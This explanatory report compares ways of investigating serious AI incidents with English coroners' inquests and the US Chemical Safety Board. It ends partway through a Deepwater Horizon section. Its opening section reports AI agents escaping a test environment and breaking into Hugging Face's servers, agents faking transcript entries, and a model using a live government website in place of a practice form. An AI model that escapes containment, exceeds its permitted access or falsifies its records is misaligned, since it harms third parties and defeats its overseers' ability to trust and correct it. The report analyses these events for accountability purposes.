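# Who should investigate serious AI incidents, and with how much independence

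## What an incident investigation is for, and what independence means

An incident investigation starts from a harmful event or a near miss and works backwards to its causes. Many governments have permanent bodies that do this for aviation, and some also have them for railways, shipping, industrial accidents and sudden deaths. Their investigators collect evidence, publish an account of what happened and recommend changes.

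In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident made it pressing to decide who should investigate when an AI system does serious harm, and how free the investigator should be from the company that built it. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on OpenAI's premises and by agreement with the company. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a public investigator to work with METR. But in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported, they pointed out that the only people known to have examined the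 incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

A model is the trained software at the core of an AI system. It takes in text or other data and produces more of it. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that runs in a loop, picking an action, seeing the result, and picking another. One model can power thousands of agents at once. A transcript records a single agent's run, including its actions and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out along the way. Transcripts are the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, but they are less trustworthy, since METR estimated that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

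A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or came close to causing, death, major damage or unauthorised intrusion. Some legal definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in force and finds that the European Union's AI Act counts mainly harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Near misses matter because much of what went wrong in 2026 did little damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at the AI developer Anthropic that could not load a practice form and so filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. That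 case was probably not a serious incident, but a model that uses a live system in place of a practice one could do much more harm elsewhere.

### Four inquiries into one event

A single event can lead to four kinds of inquiry, with different aims and powers. The Hugging Face breach has led to all four, if METR's work counts as a safety investigation.

A company's own review usually starts first. The company wants to repair its systems and reassure its customers, and it needs no legal power to get the evidence, because it owns the logs and employs the witnesses. OpenAI put its review under its own Safety and Security Committee, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). In the technical report that followed in August, OpenAI said the review aimed to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a repeat. It also hired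 outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

A company's review of itself can be candid. OpenAI disclosed that its on-call staff had looked into suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had advised that the test did not need to stop. It conceded that early signals could have led to a quicker response. But the company also decides what to leave out. OpenAI's published report omits the prompt its researchers wrote for the agents, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It also contains no code, although Hugging Face's account of the same attack does.

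A safety investigation tries to find causes and prevent a repeat, not to punish or award damages. It typically produces recommendations, each of which asks a named recipient to take a specific action. The investigator can't enforce them, but a statutory investigator can compel evidence. Arnold and Llerena, in passages quoted by Common Dreams, give the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board. It can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. Arnold and Llerena think no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for AI. However, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a bill that would set up a board. METR tried to find out what happened, as a safety investigator would, but had none of the powers.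 Its aim was also narrower, because its agreement with OpenAI put the company's planned fixes out of scope.

An enforcement case is about whether the company broke a law, and it can end in a penalty, an order, a settlement or nothing. Enforcers have strong powers on paper. In early August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered the company to appear and bring documents. California opened an investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

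How much these orders produced is in dispute. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's account is a litigant's allegation, but if even half of it is right, a subpoena does not give an investigator immediate access to the facts.

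That complaint opened the fourth kind of inquiry, a lawsuit or prosecution, in which a court decides whether a defendant is liable or guilty. California filed it on 16 November and, as Boone reported, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. It also seeks civil penalties. In a civil case each side can use the court's authority to get documents and sworn testimony from the other, and in a criminal case the police can also ask for search warrants. These are the strongest powers of any kind of inquiry, but a court uses them to decide the claims in front of it. A judge can find that OpenAI misled its customers without working out why the agents behaved as they did, and if the parties settle, much of the evidence may stay private.

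Legislatures can also investigate. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a Senate investigation of the breach in September, led by Josh Hawley. It fits none of the four, because senators don't decide liability or run a technical laboratory, but they can put facts on the public record.

The inquiries also interfere with one another. An engineer who tells a safety investigator that she saw the warning and ignored it helps a plaintiff, and her employer's lawyers will have told her so before the interview. For this reason, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages suits.

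### Five questions about independence

Nearly everyone in the Hugging Face incident either asked for independence or claimed it. METR put the word in the title of its report. Pusateri listed the publication of independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken. A coalition of AI policy and research leaders sent a letter asking the US government for an independent investigation, plainly meaning one that OpenAI had not arranged (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

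Independence here means freedom from the investigated company, and from government, on five separate points:

1. Who opens the inquiry?
2. Who sets its scope?
3. Who controls the evidence?
4. Who has the last word on the text?
5. Who pays, and who appoints the investigators?

An inquiry can do well on some of these and badly on others. METR's began because OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI set the dates it would cover and requested one of its seven questions. OpenAI supplied the transcripts; METR could ask for more, and got more, but could not search the company's systems itself. OpenAI could also redact non-public material before publication, although the two had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR was largely independent of OpenAI only in its funding. It took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

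The first and third questions probably deserve the most weight. Readers can allow for a narrow scope if the investigators state it, and for redactions if they mark them, as METR did on its first page, but not for an inquiry that never opened or a record that no outsider knew to ask for. Transcripts are only some of the records that matter. Sidhu and colleagues say an investigator may need, among other things, records of changes to an agent's permissions, design decisions made after release, and how staff approved steps or raised concerns with their superiors. A company can withhold all of these even while sharing many transcripts with an outsider.

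The same five questions apply to independence from government. A regulator that approved the failed system, or a ministry that bought it, would not make a convincing investigator. In the 1970s Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation so that the board could criticise the department's regulators. Public funding also makes an investigator dependent on the legislature, which can cut the investigator's budget if it dislikes the findings.

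### The developer knows most and has most to lose

Outside investigators can't yet exclude the developer, because they need its help. METR's team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets it was giving them. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that METR could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team used another OpenAI model for much of the reading. That model's safety filters interfered at first, and OpenAI had to switch them off. After an air crash, an investigator can seek help from retired engineers or from another airline that flies the same aircraft, but no other company runs a developer's unreleased prototype.

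The company that knows all this also has the strongest interest in what an investigation concludes. OpenAI traced the escape to previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the software that supplied its agents with code packages, and to models that keep going when a task is impossible. The California Attorney General traces it further back, to OpenAI's decision to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both accounts of that week in July could be true, but a company has good reason to stop at the software flaws, while a plaintiff will want to show that the culture was at fault. A safety investigator ought to keep tracing causes as long as someone could still act on the findings, which will sometimes mean going further back than the developer would like.

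Outside investigators can have a conflict of interest too. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI developers. During the investigation, it was aware that it might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, which is some of the best available evidence that relying on a company's consent for access limits an investigator's independence, even when the investigator refuses a fee.

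Older institutions have had to deal with the same problem, and three of them gave the company three different places in the inquiry.

A coroner in England or Wales is an independent judicial officer who must investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A company whose conduct is at issue can take part as an interested person, with the right to see evidence and question witnesses. A coroner who finds a risk of further deaths writes a prevention of future deaths report to a body that could act, and that body must reply.

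The US Chemical Safety Board is a small federal agency that sends its own investigators to explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial sites, and publishes the causes and its recommendations. It cannot fine anyone. It gathers evidence from the company but does not include the company on the investigating team.

Under its party system, the National Transportation Safety Board makes the manufacturer, the operator and other organisations formal parties to an investigation so their specialists can help establish the facts. The Board's own staff lead the work and write the report.

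## How coroners investigate deaths

Unlike METR, a coroner in England and Wales does not need a company's consent to investigate. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, coroners must investigate when they learn of a body in their area and have reason to suspect that the death was violent, unnatural or unexplained, or that it occurred in custody or other state detention. The duty depends on the kind of death, whatever the suspected cause, so a coroner may examine a hospital, a gas boiler or a social media app.

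### From the death to the conclusion

Coroners close most cases after a post-mortem examination or a few enquiries. If a death still looks unnatural or unexplained, the coroner holds an inquest, a public hearing that usually has no jury. The inquest has to establish who the person was and how, when and where they died (Carter, *What can be learnt from coroners' inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'*, 2026). Most of the time goes on how they died. In a case of suicide, that question can cover events well before the day of the death. The Court of Appeal decided in 2023 that a coroner may consider what made a person's mental health worse and whether those things caused the death (Doughty Street Chambers, *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law*, 2026).

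Coroners get most of their evidence by asking for it. The law firm Mills & Reeve wrote in *The Coroners' Regulations & Rules* (2019) that coroners still relied on organisations' good will for statements, reports and documents. If someone refuses, the coroner can send a formal notice under Schedule 5 to the 2009 Act. The notice can require anyone to testify, write a statement, hand over documents or produce any other relevant thing for inspection or testing. Until July 2013, coroners could summon witnesses but could hardly ever demand documents, according to Weightmans' *Disclosure to and by the coroner*.

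The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is £1,000, according to vLex's *Coronial Castigation*, which describes two coroners who imposed fines, one on an NHS trust and one on the clinical lead of a therapeutic community. A fine that small embarrasses a hospital but would barely affect a large technology company. Altering or concealing evidence is a separate criminal offence. The 2009 Act also contains a power to search premises and seize evidence, but *Binding the Crown*, published by Local Government Lawyer, notes that ministers have not brought it into force.

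Interested persons in an inquest include the dead person's close relatives and anyone whose act or omission may have caused or contributed to the death. The coroner can add others with a sufficient interest. A company under suspicion therefore has much the same rights as the family.

Interested persons see the relevant evidence before the hearing. In court, the coroner questions each witness first, then the interested persons or their lawyers do, and the witness's own lawyer goes last. A company's barrister may cross-examine a bereaved parent or a medical expert, and the family's barrister may cross-examine the company's executives. The coroner has to stop irrelevant or improper questions. Lawyers can argue points of law, but nobody may address the coroner about the facts, so a company can't finish with a speech giving its version of events, as it would at a trial.

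The coroner then reaches a conclusion on the balance of probabilities. It may be a short label, such as accident, suicide or natural causes, or a narrative of a few sentences. If the evidence supports none of these, the coroner records an open conclusion. To count as a cause, something must have contributed more than minimally to the death. A conclusion must not appear to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person.

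### The warning and the reply

According to Carter, a coroner must write a prevention of future deaths report if anything in the investigation raises a concern that circumstances will create a risk of other deaths, and the coroner thinks someone should act. The duty is in paragraph 7 of Schedule 5, and regulations 28 and 29 of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013 set the procedure. The coroner can send the report to a person, a company or a public body.

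Guidance from the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the system, leaves the choice of remedy to the person or organization that receives the coroner's report. Many reports therefore state concerns without making the detailed recommendations that another kind of investigator would make.

The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The Chief Coroner normally publishes the report and the replies.

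A recipient that does not reply faces few consequences. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, the Chief Coroner may name it on a public list and removes the name once it replies. The coroner cannot fine the recipient or order it to make changes, and the coroner's role ends with the reply, even if the recipient never does what it promised.

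Other coroners' systems differ in who writes the recommendations and who must respond to them. In the Australian state of Victoria, coroners make recommendations outright, and public bodies must reply within three months and state what action they will take. The English duty to reply also covers private companies. In Ontario, a jury of five members of the public hears the evidence and writes the recommendations. Recipients there have no legal duty to respond, although the chief coroner's office asks them to. A jury's recommendations may carry some moral weight, but a jury seems poorly suited to writing them on a technical subject unless it has very good expert witnesses.

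### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London, took her own life on 21 November 2017. Her inquest is probably the most thorough attempt by any coroner to examine recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, opened his investigation the day she died and finished the inquest almost five years later, on 30 September 2022.

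Walker began by writing to the companies. Adams reported in *Coroner Demands Social Media Firms Hand Over Molly Russell Data* that his demands for Molly's account data from Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat were thought to be the first of their kind in a British inquest. *A family's battle against the tech giants* (2022), by the family's solicitor, Merry Varney, tells the family's side of what followed. Pinterest supplied its material promptly and all at once. Its records showed each image Molly had seen, when she saw it, and whether she saved, enlarged or just paused on it.

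Meta, which owns Instagram, took far longer. Its first disclosure reached the family the night before a preliminary hearing in late September 2020 and covered only posts that Molly had saved, liked or shared. The family asked for more within weeks, but Varney says that by February 2021 Meta was unwilling to discuss the request. The material the family did have was hard to use. The law firm's *Pre-inquest reviews into the death of Molly Russell* describes redacted content and "enormous" spreadsheets full of links to private or deactivated profiles.

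A year later, on 18 February 2022, Walker ordered Meta to provide information on what its algorithms had shown Molly, or how they selected what to promote to her. He also asked for research and for material from private accounts. Meta had argued that data protection law prevented this, but it then produced the equivalent of 36,000 pages. Nobody could read that much before the April hearing, so Walker had to postpone it, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family deeply disappointed by inquest adjournment* (2022). On the evening of 23 August, less than a month before the new date, Meta handed over more than 1,200 further posts. Varney says they included some of the most horrific videos the court would see.

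Meta and Pinterest also wanted their executives to give evidence by video link. Walker refused and ordered the executives to come from the United States, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Coroner in Molly Russell inquest rules that Meta and Pinterest must send* (2022). At the hearing, Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone of Meta defended many of the posts that the family's barrister showed her, saying that people should be able to express such feelings.

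The inquest heard that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them, about one in eight, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (The Star, *Bereaved UK father criticises social media firms' response to tragedy*, 2023). But Varney says Meta never disclosed everything Molly had viewed. That mattered because a full record would have shown what the algorithm chose for her, rather than mostly what she chose herself.

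Walker concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". His warning, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022), says that algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Walker thought the material had probably affected her mental health and contributed more than minimally to her death. The inquest needed only a finding about what the software did to Molly, and he did not explain how either company's system ranked posts or why it kept choosing this material.

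He sent the report on 13 October 2022 to the culture secretary, the MP Damian Collins, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. It raised six concerns:

- no separation between adults and children on the platforms
- no age checks at sign-up
- content that the platforms did not tailor to age
- the use of algorithms to supply content together with adverts
- no access or control for parents
- no way to link a child's account to a parent's

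Walker went further than coroners usually do and recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new legislation. He asked the companies only to consider regulating themselves.

The four companies and the government all replied. Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) responded to each concern in turn, mostly by describing features that Instagram already had or was testing. These included private accounts by default for new users under 18 and a prompt that encouraged teenagers to change topic if they dwelt on one for too long. Meta confirmed that it had no separate platform for teenagers in the UK and called the ranking of content "almost ubiquitous on the modern internet". Pinterest committed to outside auditing, which Varney welcomed in the Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*.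 Molly's father, Ian Russell, told LBC, in *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'*, that the replies, particularly Meta's, suggested "business as usual". Meta had nevertheless met its legal duty as a recipient of the coroner's report.

The government relied heavily on its Online Safety Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill became law in October 2023 and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for online safety. Walker had asked for something very like this, but ministers had planned it before he wrote, so he doesn't deserve much of the credit. The inquest had a clearer effect on coroners' access to data. When the minister introduced amendments on the subject in July 2023, he thanked the Russells and four other families for describing their trouble getting information (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023). One of the four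 was the family of Frankie Thomas, whose coroner had closed the inquest without relevant data from the story-sharing site Wattpad, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Bereaved families push for critical amendments to Online Safety Bill*.

### Getting the data before it disappears

Since section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 came into force on 1 April 2024, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to send a Schedule 5 notice to Ofcom, which can then demand the information from the online services it regulates. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), lists what Ofcom can get: what the child encountered, how the content reached them (including the role of algorithms), how they interacted with it, and what they posted. Ofcom has its own powers to enforce these demands, so a coroner no longer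 has to rely on a £1,000 fine.

Ofcom can also give coroners technical advice on what to ask for, so that they are not overwhelmed with irrelevant data. The guidance suggests that a description of how a recommendation system works might be more useful to a coroner than its code. That is sensible for a court with no programmers, but the company will supply the description, and the coroner will have little means of checking it.

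None of this helps if the company has already deleted the data, and some services delete quickly. Since 30 September 2025, a coroner has been able to ask Ofcom for a data preservation notice, which requires a service to keep for a year the data it holds about a dead child. The coroner can extend the period by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary. However, the coroner must name the services, and a notice can't save an account nobody knows about or posts the child removed.

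Companies seem to comply when coroners use the power. Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act* (2026) records 26 preservation requests in the last three months of 2025 and 93 between January and 29 May 2026, and services complied with all of them. But the 2025 requests came from only seven of the more than seventy coroner areas in England and Wales, and the 2026 requests from thirteen. Cheshire made four in 2025 and none in the following five months. Coroners made even fewer requests for the information itself, only thirteen in just over two years. Ofcom can also write its own report for a coroner on a death at any age, which might make up for some of the missing expertise, but it had not yet issued one.

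The crossbench peer Beeban Kidron told the House of Lords in January 2026 that coroners were not routinely using the new powers (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament responded with "Jools' Law", section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, after a campaign by Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools Sweeney died in April 2022. The law requires a senior coroner to tell Ofcom within five working days about the death of a child aged 5 to 17, and Ofcom then issues preservation notices. The coroner need not notify Ofcom if the death needs no investigation or if the child's internet use is not relevant to it. During the March debate on the bill (2026), a peer who had tabled a similar amendment objected that this second exception was too broad, but the exception stayed in much the same terms.

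The new duty was not yet in force in late July 2026. When it takes effect, the first preservation period will fall from a year to six months. If the data stayed with the companies throughout, an inquest as long as Molly Russell's would need about nine extensions, and a coroner who forgot one could lose the evidence.

### Inquests involving chatbots

Chatbots have started to come up in inquests, so far mainly in accounts of a person's last hours. A coroner's court in Winchester heard that 16-year-old Luca Cella Walker had asked ChatGPT about ways to kill himself hours before he did so, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT*. In Bolton, an inquest into the death of 23-year-old Charlotte Leader ended with an open conclusion because the pathologist could not find a cause of death. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved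 in Bolton Woman's Death* that her last recorded phone activity was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help. A coroner can learn from such messages what was said, but would need the developer's records to learn why the chatbot answered as it did and whether the developer had seen such answers before.

The data laws that followed Molly Russell's inquest would often not help here. They cover children, so they would not have applied to Leader. They also work through services that Ofcom regulates, and Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does not cover chatbots that let users talk only to the bot, do not search several websites for answers and cannot generate pornography. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* reports that ministers gained a power in 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Act. Until they use it, a coroner who wants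 records from the company behind an uncovered chatbot must rely on the ordinary Schedule 5 notice and whatever cooperation the company offers.

That notice is weaker when the company is abroad. In October 2025, after the death of Leo Barber, Edmund Gritt, an assistant coroner in south London, sent Google the *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (2025). It raised the concern that vulnerable people could reach harmful material from providers that are outside England and Wales and beyond the section 101 process. The same problem could arise with AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

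A Canadian case shows the same problem with much more at stake. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and also died. The province's chief coroner ordered a public inquest (2026) into all nine deaths. OpenAI said that it had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June after flagging her use of it, and that she got around the ban with a second account. The most important evidence would be what OpenAI's staff saw in June and why they responded as they did. But the chief coroner said he had no power to compel an American firm to take part, though he expected most businesses to cooperate because it was in their interests, as CFJC Today reported in *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*. He would therefore depend on voluntary cooperation for that evidence, much as METR did.

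### How well the design would suit AI

On most of the five questions about independence, a coroner is more independent than METR could be. The law determines when an inquiry opens, the coroner sets its scope and writes the findings, and a local council pays for the inquiry. The company can ask for redactions before publication, but the Chief Coroner decides whether to make them. The weak point is getting evidence on time. Walker had a legal power to demand Meta's records but still received the last of them about a month before the hearing.

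He might not have received them at all without the family's lawyers, who noticed what was missing and kept going back to court for it. Jools Sweeney was the same age as Molly, and his death also raised questions about social media, but his final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. TikTok had refused to give police his data without a court order, which the officer couldn't get because she was not investigating a serious enough offence. His mother commissioned her own experts and went to the High Court, which ordered a fresh inquest in July 2026, partly because the first inquiry had been insufficient. Doughty Street Chambers warn against generalising from the case, since some of the court's reasons had nothing to do with social media. Even so, the rights of an interested person are most useful to a family with good lawyers and a lot of stamina, and the quality of the inquiry shouldn't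 depend on that.

Another difficulty is the technical capability of coroners' courts, which Doughty Street Chambers describe as a continuing challenge. In Molly Russell's inquest, Varney clicked through thousands of Instagram links herself, and a child psychiatrist advised the court on the effects of the content. That was a reasonable way to judge how the posts might affect a depressed 14-year-old, but it would not work for the transcripts of hundreds of AI agents.

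The biggest limitation of an inquest is that it normally looks at one death. Walker could establish that Instagram had supplied Molly with harmful posts she had not asked for, but not how many other teenagers had the same experience, or whether a change to the algorithm would have prevented it. A safety investigator would want Meta's data on all of those users. Coroners publish their warnings, so someone else can look for patterns across cases, but no coroner is responsible for doing so for a particular product. Coroners also have a duty to investigate only when someone has died. The agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, so under this system no one would have had to investigate them.

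## How the US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can investigate an accident even if nobody died. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it began work in 1998. Senators modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. It is small for a federal agency, with 42 staff and a budget of $14.4 million in the year to September 2025, according to the CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). By law it has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The staff investigate, and the members vote on the results.

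### What triggers an investigation

The board's statute, reprinted as *Legislative Authority*, requires it to investigate any accidental release of a hazardous substance into the air that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It may not decline to investigate a release that killed or seriously injured a member of the public, or one that could have caused a number of such casualties, so its duties include some near misses.

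In practice, the board chooses which accidents to investigate. Since March 2020, plant owners have had to report serious releases to it. The CSB received 120 reports in the year to September 2025 and sent staff to six new incidents. It says it lacks the resources to attend more, and it publishes short summaries of some of the accidents it could not attend. Under the CSB's *Board Order 028* (2026), the chairperson decides which investigations to open, and the other members can vote to call the investigators back.

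The company has no say in that decision. The board relies on companies to report their own accidents, but an explosion is hard to hide from people nearby. An AI agent's escape might leave no trace outside the developer's own logs, so a body investigating AI incidents would depend much more on developers having a duty to report them and facing penalties if they don't.

### Strong powers to ask, none to punish

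Once it has opened a case, the board can order people to testify under oath, hand over documents or answer written questions. Its investigators can enter the site of a serious release, inspect equipment and records, and take samples. They don't always have to compel cooperation. The CSB's *Board Order 012 Deposition Procedures* distinguishes informal interviews from testimony under legal order, which its general counsel controls.

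The board's subpoenas can cover more than the accident under investigation. After a release in 2015, one company argued that the board could ask only about the cause of that release, and a district judge refused to enforce some of the board's demands. EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases* reported that a federal appeals court ruled for the board, holding that it could also seek information about potential releases.

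The board cannot fine a company, write regulations or order a plant to change anything. If an owner fails to report a release, it can refer the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has enforcement powers. Otherwise it can only publish its findings and make recommendations. The law bars the use of those findings in damages suits.

Only the head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor have a statutory duty to answer the board's recommendations. They must reply in writing within 180 days and give reasons if they refuse. Companies can ignore the board, and some do, whereas an English coroner can require a company to reply. In October 2026 the board complained that the paint and resin maker Yenkin-Majestic had not acted on its recommendations after a fatal explosion in Ohio in 2021. The company had not answered the board's letters, including one sent after it pleaded guilty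 to a federal crime connected with the explosion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026).

### From the site to the vote

The board's largest current case concerns a storage tank that failed just after 7 a.m. on 26 May 2026 at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington. The tank released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that breaks down wood for paper. Eleven workers died. A team from the board was in Longview by the end of that week.

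The board published an update three months later, on 28 August, while it was still looking for the cause. OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) describes the board's findings. In July 2025 an inspection contractor had reported that the tank's lower walls were thinner than the safe minimum. The contractor rated the tank not fit for continued service unless the company corrected the fault, and recommended an internal inspection and repairs. Nippon Dynawave did neither, and it kept using the tank after the same contractor found thin walls again in October 2025 and February 2026.

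The board's staff also reconstructed the last few hours. One vessel drew liquor from the tank, and shortly before 2 a.m. the mill took that vessel out of service for repairs. Liquor kept flowing into the tank, which was nearly full by about 6:20 and failed within the hour. Most of the dead were in a maintenance shop on a lower floor. When the company radioed for its emergency team, it did not say that white liquor had escaped, and one rescuer was seriously burned after wading into a pool he took for water. The finding about the radio call could save a life at another mill, though it is unrelated to why the tank failed.

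Examining the physical evidence takes longer. Contractors have been taking the tank apart and preserving the pieces since early August, under protocols that the board and state investigators reviewed. The company expected to finish this work in December and have the metal tested in a laboratory in early 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). It did not expect to identify a final root cause before late spring or summer.

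A regulator finished its own inquiry much sooner. On 20 November the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries cited the company for 75 violations and fined it about $9.2 million, the largest workplace safety fine in the state's history. PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026) reports that the department's staff interviewed more than 70 witnesses and reviewed more than 40,000 documents. They concluded that the company knew the tank's walls were dangerously thin and kept using it. That was enough to punish Nippon Dynawave, so the state could close its case without waiting for the laboratory. The owner of a similar tank also needs to know how the steel became so thin and why it gave way when it did.

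Under the CSB's *Board Order 040 Investigations Program* (2017), the staff determine the root causes, and the board members review drafts of the report and vote on the final version. They can vote at a public meeting or, under *Board Order 01* (2025), in writing. They also vote on each recommendation and on any later change to its status. The statute exempts the board's reports from review by any federal agency or court, so nobody outside the board can require changes.

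### What an investigated company may do

The statute gives employees and their representatives the same right to take part in the board's inspections as they have in ordinary workplace safety inspections. It gives the company no such right, so the company's role depends mostly on the board's practice.

In *Employee Participation*, the CSB promises workers' representatives the same treatment as companies on several points. Both can comment on the protocols for testing equipment and other evidence, watch the tests and see the results. If the board lets the company check a draft report or recommendation for factual errors before publication, it must give the workers a similar chance. A 2018 order says workers should also be able to join site visits and attend meetings, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Adopts Order on Worker Participation* (2018). This is a useful check on companies,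 because one that tries to persuade the board to remove an awkward passage knows that people who worked with the equipment may be reading the same draft.

A company under investigation by the board has fewer rights than an interested person at an inquest. In *What to Expect When the Chemical Safety Board Shows Up*, the law firm FBT Gibbons warns plant owners that the board does not have to show them witness statements. An engineer can therefore talk to investigators, and her employer may not learn what she said.

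The company is also not a party to the investigation, though it could be in one run by the National Transportation Safety Board. It can comment on the CSB investigators' plan for cutting open a valve and watch them do it, but it isn't part of the team that interprets what they find.

The board treats trade secrets similarly. A company that wants information withheld must convince the board that publishing it would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. Even then, the board can share the information with other federal officials, and it cannot use the rule to keep anything from Congress. OpenAI, by contrast, had a right to redact METR's report. The board's rule seems clearly better because it protects real secrets without letting the company decide what counts as one.

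### The Deepwater Horizon disputes

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killing eleven people. Several public bodies investigated, including a joint team from the Coast Guard and the Interior Department's offshore regulator. The board opened its own investigation and was soon in two disputes about the companies' role.

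The first concerned the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. The joint team controlled it, and a contractor was testing it in New Orleans. In December 2010 the board asked the Interior Department to stop the tests until employees of Transocean and Cameron, the device's manufacturer, no longer had a hands-on role. The board argued that their involvement damaged the credibility of the results.

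Few people knew the device as well as the staff of Cameron and Transocean, so there was a respectable case for having them at the test. But the board's own practice suggests that a company's engineers can contribute without touching the evidence, by explaining the device, criticising the test plan and watching every step. The board was right to object, even if nobody tampered with anything, because a result that cleared either company would convince few people if its own staff had helped to run the test.

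The second dispute was about the board's right to investigate at all. Between November 2010 and April 2011, the board sent Transocean five subpoenas, requesting, among other things, everything the company's internal investigators had collected and everything Transocean had given the joint team. In October 2011 Transocean refused, arguing that the board had no authority over the accident. Government lawyers then asked a federal court in Houston to enforce the subpoenas.

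The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013) goes through the company's arguments, most of which turned on a few words in the statute:

- **Marine oil spills.** The board may not investigate marine oil spills that the National Transportation Safety Board is authorised to investigate. The judge held that the board was investigating the blowout, the explosion and the release of gas, all of which came before the oil reached the sea. In any case, the other board seemed to have no authority over a foreign-registered rig about 50 miles offshore.
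- **Stationary source.** A release must come from a stationary source, and Transocean said a floating rig was not one. The judge decided that the rig, together with the pipe connecting it to the seabed, was an installation and therefore counted.
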